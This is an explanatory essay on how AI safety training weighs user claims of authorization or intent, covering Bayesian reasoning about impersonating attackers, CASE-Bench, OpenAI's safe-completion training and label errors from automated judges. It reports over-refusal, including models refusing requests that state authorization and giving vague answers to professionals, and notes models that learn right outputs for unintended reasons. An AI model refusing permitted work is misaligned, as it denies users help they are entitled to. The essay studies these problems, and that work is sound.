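One view is that claims about the user should carry little weight because anyone can make them. OpenAI follows this view for the most dangerous information, forbidding detailed instructions for making chemical or biological weapons, for example, "regardless of context". It applies the same reasoning to political persuasion. If a man describes himself and asks the model to change his vote, the model should offer general arguments rather than tailored ones. Otherwise, anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

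The opposing view is that a claim changes who is likely to be asking. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message in a given context and choose the best response for the whole group. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, but it can answer others even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little damage. A user's stated reasons can also change how Claude should respond. For example, Claude may give more latitude on maximum medication doses if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people can pretend to be doctors.

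Supporters of this view also argue that claims shift responsibility. Someone who lies to get an answer is partly to blame for the result, and businesses that build on Claude accept responsibility for its appropriate use on their platforms. But shifting the blame doesn't help the victim, so this argument is weaker when the possible harm is severe.

The two views partly differ over how attackers will react. Suppose 1% of the people who ask about the hospital workstation are intruders. If 20% of the honest askers and 5% of the intruders say they are technicians, the share of intruders among those who make the claim is

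$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.05}{0.01 \times 0.05 + 0.99 \times 0.20} \approx 0.25\%$$

Someone who claims authorization is four times less likely to be an intruder. But if the model helps more readily when it sees the claim, and every intruder learns to make it, intruders rise to about 4.8% of the people making it, and the claim becomes a warning sign. Models may have learned something like this before the cyber defense competition, where they refused requests that stated authorization more often than requests that didn't.

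Whether the claim should decide the response depends on the stakes. If an honest user gains $B$ from an answer and misuse costs $H$, answering does more good than harm when the share of intruders is below

$$\frac{B}{B + H}$$

If misuse does ten times as much harm as an honest user gains in benefit, the limit is about 9%, and the model should answer with or without the claim. At 10,000 times, the limit is 0.01%, and it should refuse either way. At 100 times, the limit is about 1%, so the model should answer if the share is 0.25% and refuse if it is 4.8%. Personas should therefore matter most at intermediate stakes. The training data still needs to include them at low and high stakes, so that the model learns to ignore them there.

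OpenAI's rules treat stated harmful intent very differently from stated good intent. A model should calculate the volume of a "spherical bomb" with a radius of one meter when the question is only about geometry, but refuse if the user wants to know how much explosive to buy. This makes sense because few people have a reason to invent harmful intent, whereas attackers can benefit from claiming to mean well. When intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, the model should usually assume good intent. It should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

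OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates to these rules, in December 2025 and August 2026. The updates mainly concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own abilities. The notes mention no change to the rules on dangerous information or stated intent.

Stronger evidence than the user's word would narrow the disagreement. Campbell and colleagues note that authorization in real security work is explicit, auditable and tied to a person's role. A hospital could send the model a signed-in employee's role, and the model could give that more weight than a claim typed in the chat. Developers should then treat verified and unverified authorization as different feature values.

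### How context changes human judgments

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much context changes people's safety judgments. It pairs each of 450 harmful-looking requests from SORRY-Bench with two contexts, one meant to make the request safe and one meant to make it unsafe. The contexts follow contextual integrity, a theory from privacy research in which a flow of information is judged by details such as who sends it, who receives it and under what conditions.

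About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, whereas many test sets rely on only a few annotators. Sun and colleagues chose the number of annotators using a power analysis, which estimates how many judgments are needed to detect a difference reliably.

Context had a statistically significant effect on people's judgments (p < 0.0001). With nearly 19,000 judgments, even a small effect could be significant, and the researchers wrote the contexts to push people one way or the other. The result shows that context can change the right label, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users supply such context.

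Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page compares seven models' judgments with the human majority, using three ways of asking for a judgment. Agreement ranged from 78% for GPT-4o to 89% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models date from 2024 or earlier. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches with human judgments in safe contexts, particularly among commercial models.

A majority label can hide a close vote. If 60% of all potential annotators would call a request safe, a panel of three has a 65% chance of reaching that verdict, and a panel of 21 has an 83% chance. Sun and colleagues' *CASE-Bench* repository includes every individual judgment, so developers can separate clear cases from close ones. The repository also shows a limit to voting, since it labels every request about child-related crimes "unsafe" whatever the context.

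People also disagreed about safety labels in Moshood and colleagues' check of edited requests and in Neuwinger and colleagues' multilingual data. In the multilingual data, raters rejected "harmless" labels much more often than "harmful" ones. *Contextualized Evaluations*, which studied general requests rather than safety, found that giving evaluators context could reverse the ranking of two models and made the evaluators rely less on surface features of the responses.

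When reviewers remain divided, developers can write a policy and apply it consistently, or accept more than one response as correct. Counting either refusal or compliance as an error in these cases would make over-refusal or under-refusal look worse than it is.

### Judging the output instead of the request

OpenAI has tried to avoid some of these decisions by training models to give safe answers rather than to choose between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method. It begins with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the more technically worded request in full and refused the other. The researchers call the refused one more explicitly malicious, but neither states a harmful purpose, so o3 may have reacted only to the phrasing.

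In the supervised stage, the model learns to consult a written policy and choose one of three kinds of response. It can answer directly, give only high-level information that stays within the policy, or refuse with a reason and an alternative. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response $i$ by

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

where $h_i$ is helpfulness and $s_i$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal earns little, while a refusal that offers a useful alternative can earn more. The product also allows some trade-off. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.6 earns 0.54, slightly more than a fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.5.

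To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe completions but differs from o3 in many other ways. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged responses to 2,000 real user prompts about illicit behavior.

| Comparison | Responses judged safe, refusal training | Responses judged safe, safe completions | Refusal training more helpful | Safe completions more helpful |
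| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched versions | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

In a separate automatic evaluation of about 9,000 prompts, GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and 10 points safer on malicious ones. Its mistakes were also less serious. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe responses could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

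With the matched versions, the automatic helpfulness score rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. The scale partly guarantees this, because it gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice or alternatives a higher one. The safe-completion version did slightly worse on safety for malicious requests about illicit behavior, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor.

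In September 2025, OpenAI made safe completion the refusal style in its Model Spec. Other researchers keep the decision to refuse and change only what the refusal contains. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Does safe completion reduce the need for crossed data?

Safe completion should reduce the number of combinations in which the right response depends on the persona. A general explanation of how password recovery works may be acceptable whether the user is a technician, a student or an intruder, so the model can give it without determining which.

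But the method still depends on intent in some cases. OpenAI's policy requires a refusal when the user clearly states a harmful purpose, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. The training data therefore has to include examples with the same topic and wording but different purposes. The model also has to learn how much detail is safe, which depends on the topic and the stakes. An honest professional who needs exact figures may get only general advice, a milder form of over-refusal that wouldn't show up in a count of refusals.

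*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sets of harmless, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task. Models often failed to stay safe across all the versions in a set, and their responses to dual-use requests were unreliable when the requests were paraphrased. High-level answers on risky topics were not always safe either. Responses that turned an ambiguous request into a safer task were much less likely to be unsafe.

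These results strongly support using crossed test data, even when a model uses safe completions. The case for crossed training data is less certain because Yuan and colleagues did not compare safe-completion training with and without it.

### Label errors and automated judges

A model can learn a shortcut even from a dataset that is balanced by design if the labels are wrong more often for some combinations of features than for others. Suppose a developer creates 1,000 requests that include a claim of authorization and 1,000 that don't, with half of each group harmful. An automated judge labels all the harmful requests correctly, but it mislabels 20% of the harmless requests that include a claim and 2% of those that don't.

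| Labels in the dataset | Share labeled harmful, with claim | Share labeled harmful, without claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's labels | 60% | 51% |
| Requests dropped when the judge disagrees with the design | 55.6% | 50.5% |

The judge's errors create a correlation between authorization and harm that the design had removed. Dropping disputed requests only partly removes it. If the judge's error rate were the same in every cell, its errors would make the labels noisy but would not create this correlation.

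Labeling errors are plausibly uneven across combinations. Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI's intent classifier sometimes labels dual-use requests as malicious. They used it to report results rather than to label training data, but a similar classifier in a data pipeline would mislabel many of the cells that crossing is supposed to fill. The mismatches in safe contexts on CASE-Bench point to the same risk.

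A guard model's classifications also depend on its definition of harm. *Safety for Whom?* notes that the election category in LlamaGuard-3, a widely used guard, covers false information about electoral systems but not targeted persuasion. A developer who accepts LlamaGuard-3's classifications cannot train a model to distinguish factual political questions from manipulation.

Judges that score responses can cause the same problem. If a judge gives lower safety scores to answers that mention a weapon, reinforcement learning will teach the model to avoid mentioning weapons. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

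Developers can prevent some of these errors by correcting misspellings and removing irrelevant words before the judge reads a request, so that neither can affect the label. For features that sometimes matter, such as authorization, the judge needs the full context and the written policy.

People should then check a fixed number of labels in every cell, because a low overall error rate can hide a cell with many wrong labels. The checkers should also have different backgrounds, since a panel of security engineers may share a mistaken view of what a nurse would ask.
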